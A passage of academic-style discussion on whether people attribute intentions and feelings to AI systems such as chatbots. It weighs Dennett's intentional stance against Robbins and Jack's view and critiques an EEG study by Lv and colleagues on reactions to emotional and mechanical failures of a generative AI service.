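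A researcher who studied only the student might conclude that people trust a machine more when they attribute intelligence to it, but not when they attribute experience to it. A researcher who studied only the widower might conclude the opposite. Dennett could accept both results, since he would expect people to rely on whichever attributed states are relevant to what they want from the machine. Robbins and Jack would need evidence that the widower had also arrived at his attribution differently, for example that his impression of the chatbot's sympathy grew when he was lonely while his opinion of its reasoning stayed the same.

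Lv and colleagues tried to change how volunteers understood a generative AI service by explaining it in terms of either the intentional stance or the design stance. They recorded the volunteers' brain activity while the service failed at emotional or mechanical tasks, focusing on the theta band, a range of slow brain rhythms that other research links to the detection of conflicting information. When the service failed at an emotional task, theta activity was stronger after the intentional explanation than after the design explanation. Among people who had received the design explanation, theta activity was weaker for emotional failures than for mechanical ones.

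People plausibly expect little sympathy from something they think of as an algorithm, and so are hardly surprised when it offers none, but expect more after hearing about the system's mental states. Lv and colleagues define the intentional stance as attributing intentions, desires *or emotions*, and in one place they include consciousness. The explanation they gave participants therefore combined intentions with feelings, so the result does not establish that the intentional stance brings expectations about feeling with it, as the sufficiency view says. They could have separated the two by telling one group that the assistant was trying to cheer them up and another that it felt sad for them, and then comparing the responses to the same clumsy message.

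Chatbots have a further disadvantage as a test of the two views, because their behaviour consists mostly of language learned from people who write constantly about their feelings. A user who tells a chatbot that its poem is dreadful may predict the reply quite well by imagining someone who is a little hurt and eager to please. She would then have a good reason to attribute feelings to the chatbot even if she were only trying to predict it. Researchers would learn little from a rise in those attributions about whether she had taken a second stance, and would learn more by studying a robot that clears the table without speaking.
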